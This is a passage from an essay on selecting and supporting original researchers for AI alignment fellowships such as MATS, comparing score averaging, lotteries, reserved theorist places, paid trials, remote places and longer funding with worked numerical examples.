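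| Applicant | Scores | Average | Highest averages | Each reader's favorite | Chance with floor and lottery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amir | 8, 7, 9 | 8.0 | Admitted | Admitted by reader 3 | 50% |
| Boris | 8, 8, 7 | 7.7 | Admitted | – | 0% |
| Colin | 7, 7, 8 | 7.3 | Admitted | – | 50% |
| Dina | 7, 8, 6 | 7.0 | – | – | 50% |
| Emil | 6, 7, 7 | 6.7 | – | – | 50% |
| Farah | 7, 6, 6 | 6.3 | – | – | 50% |
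| Vera | 9, 4, 5 | 6.0 | – | Admitted by reader 1 | 50% |
| Hana | 3, 9, 5 | 5.7 | – | Admitted by reader 2 | 0% |
| Ivo | 5, 5, 4 | 4.7 | – | – | 0% |
| Jun | 4, 3, 5 | 4.0 | – | – | 0% |

Ranking by average admits Boris because the readers judged only his work. Letting readers choose their favorites keeps him out only by luck, since reader 2 scored him one point below Hana. Either rule would be safer with a minimum standard for conduct. Among the candidates who met it, Amir, Colin and Dina would have the highest averages.

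Vera gets in only if one supporter is enough or she wins the draw. If disagreement counted in her favor at the rate the scientists in *Choose Your Moments* accepted, her average would gain only about 0.4 points relative to Colin's, and she would still rank below him.

The threshold matters as much as the draw. Raising it to 6.5 would exclude Vera, and Hana just misses the current threshold despite a 9 from one reader. If the draw were instead open to anyone who got a 7 or higher from at least one reader, Hana would join it and each of the seven candidates would have a 43% chance.

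Every reader scored Amir above Farah, yet the lottery has a 30% chance of admitting Farah and rejecting Amir. The program could avoid this by admitting Amir outright and drawing lots for the other two places. Vera's chance would then be 40%.

### Reserved places for theorists

Vera and Colin compete because they want the same place. A program could reserve some places for theorists and have different people judge those applicants by different criteria. MATS's separate Theory track partly does this.

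The argument for reserved places is strongest when only exceptional results matter. In another model in the same paper, March shows that the more competitors there are for first place, the more it helps to have variable results, even if the average is somewhat lower. Suppose a breakthrough means scoring at least 3 on a scale where ordinary fellows average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. An ordinary fellow has about a 0.13% chance of a breakthrough. A riskier fellow who averages −0.5 with a standard deviation of 1.5 has about a 1% chance, roughly seven times as high, but a program that selects by expected result would choose the ordinary fellow.

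The evidence from funders is limited to experience with programs such as 1000 Ideas. Vingre argues that a separate program gives uncertainty and failure a legitimacy that is hard to reproduce within a mainstream program. The Austrian Science Fund (FWF) also says the evaluation found that 1000 Ideas works best as an independent program.

Places reserved for theorists can go to weak applicants in a year when few good theorists apply. A program can reduce this problem by allowing the places to stay empty. Some people will also call themselves theorists to face less competition.

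Organizers also have to give such a rule time to work. Suppose they reserve three places in each cohort, and each theorist has a 1-in-27 chance of a breakthrough, the generous figure from the earlier example. They would need about six cohorts for an even chance of at least one breakthrough. If they judged the reserved places after two cohorts, they would probably abolish them.

### Short paid trials

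A paid trial lets selectors watch applicants work before offering them a full place. In the earlier example of 1,000 applicants for 50 places, the program could invite the top 100 for four weeks and keep the better half for another eight weeks. If judgments made during the trial correlate at 0.5 with originality, and their errors are unrelated to those in the application scores, the program would keep about 2.7 of the ten most original applicants, compared with 1.9 without a trial.

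The trial adds 200 person-weeks of stipends and supervision. The same resources would fund about 17 more full places, which would raise the number of highly original people admitted to about 2.3. The trial is therefore only slightly better in this example, but it also shows how people treat colleagues when they disagree.

But a month is short for theory. Someone who spends it discovering that a question is badly posed may look worse than someone who finishes a small experiment. Selectors could reduce this problem by asking participants to explain what they ruled out and why. Many people also can't leave a job or a family for four weeks, even with pay, when they have a 50% chance of staying on.

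Competition for places could damage the group too. If organizers will soon send half the participants home, everyone has a reason to hide their best ideas and not to help the others. Organizers could instead promise to keep everyone who meets a fixed standard, but they would then need a flexible number of places.

Participants who leave after the trial should still benefit from it. Organizations that MATS interviewed wanted mentors to write structured evaluations of fellows' research taste, speed, communication and independence. A participant whose ideas didn't suit one program could show that evaluation to another.

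### Solo and remote places

Some people do good work but make shared offices unpleasant. A program can pay them to work elsewhere and give them a mentor they speak to regularly. Funders already support people outside ordinary institutions. For example, more than 40 holders of the British Academy's small grants are independent researchers.

In the first example with Vera, friction reduced the other fellows' output by 0.95 units, and she had a 1-in-50 chance of a breakthrough. Suppose working remotely removes all the friction but makes her less likely to succeed. If a breakthrough is worth 100 ordinary fellows' output, the remote place is better unless it cuts her chance by nearly half. If a breakthrough is worth 200, a cut of about a quarter makes the remote place worse. A program should therefore be more careful about isolating someone when it expects a breakthrough from them to be more valuable.

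No study has compared solo and residential places for alignment theorists. In Zollman's model, researchers might never agree if they have both strong opinions and few contacts, and a stubborn theorist working alone has both. Regular calls with a skeptical colleague and a few days a year with the cohort would help.

A remote position suits someone who interrupts people or needs silence, but not someone who has bullied or deceived colleagues, because that person can do the same online.

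### Longer support and tolerance of failure

Admitting original people may achieve little if they have to produce results at once. *Incentives and Creativity* (Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso, 2011) compared two ways of funding biomedical scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private American funder, supported people for five years at a time, let them change direction and tolerated early failure. Standard grants from the National Institutes of Health had shorter review cycles, set out the expected results in advance and were hard to renew after a failure.

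HHMI's scientists published more high-impact papers, and more flops, than similarly accomplished scientists with NIH grants. Wang calls this the clearest evidence that a funding rule can increase exceptional work, and notes that HHMI achieved this without changing how reviewers score proposals.

The comparison wasn't randomized. HHMI may have recognized promise that didn't show in the scientists' records, and its money and prestige could also have helped. Its scientists had already proved themselves, whereas most fellows in alignment programs are beginners.

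Alignment programs are much shorter. Supporting one theorist for five years would take as much fellowship time as supporting about 22 fellows for 12 weeks each. Few programs could justify this for a beginner they had known for an hour. They could use a short fellowship to find the most promising theorists, then support a few of them for a year or two.

1000 Ideas shows that funders can tolerate failure on shorter grants too. Its grants last up to two years, and applicants are told in advance that failure is acceptable. Vingre reports that about a quarter of the funded researchers said they had missed their original aims. Most researchers had no trouble publishing, even when their hypotheses were wrong, and some failed projects led to new methods or collaborations.

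MATS's extension will reward projects that are likely to succeed if mentors endorse only fellows with good results. A mentor following HHMI's example could endorse Vera even after her definition failed, if she could explain why it failed and what she would try next.
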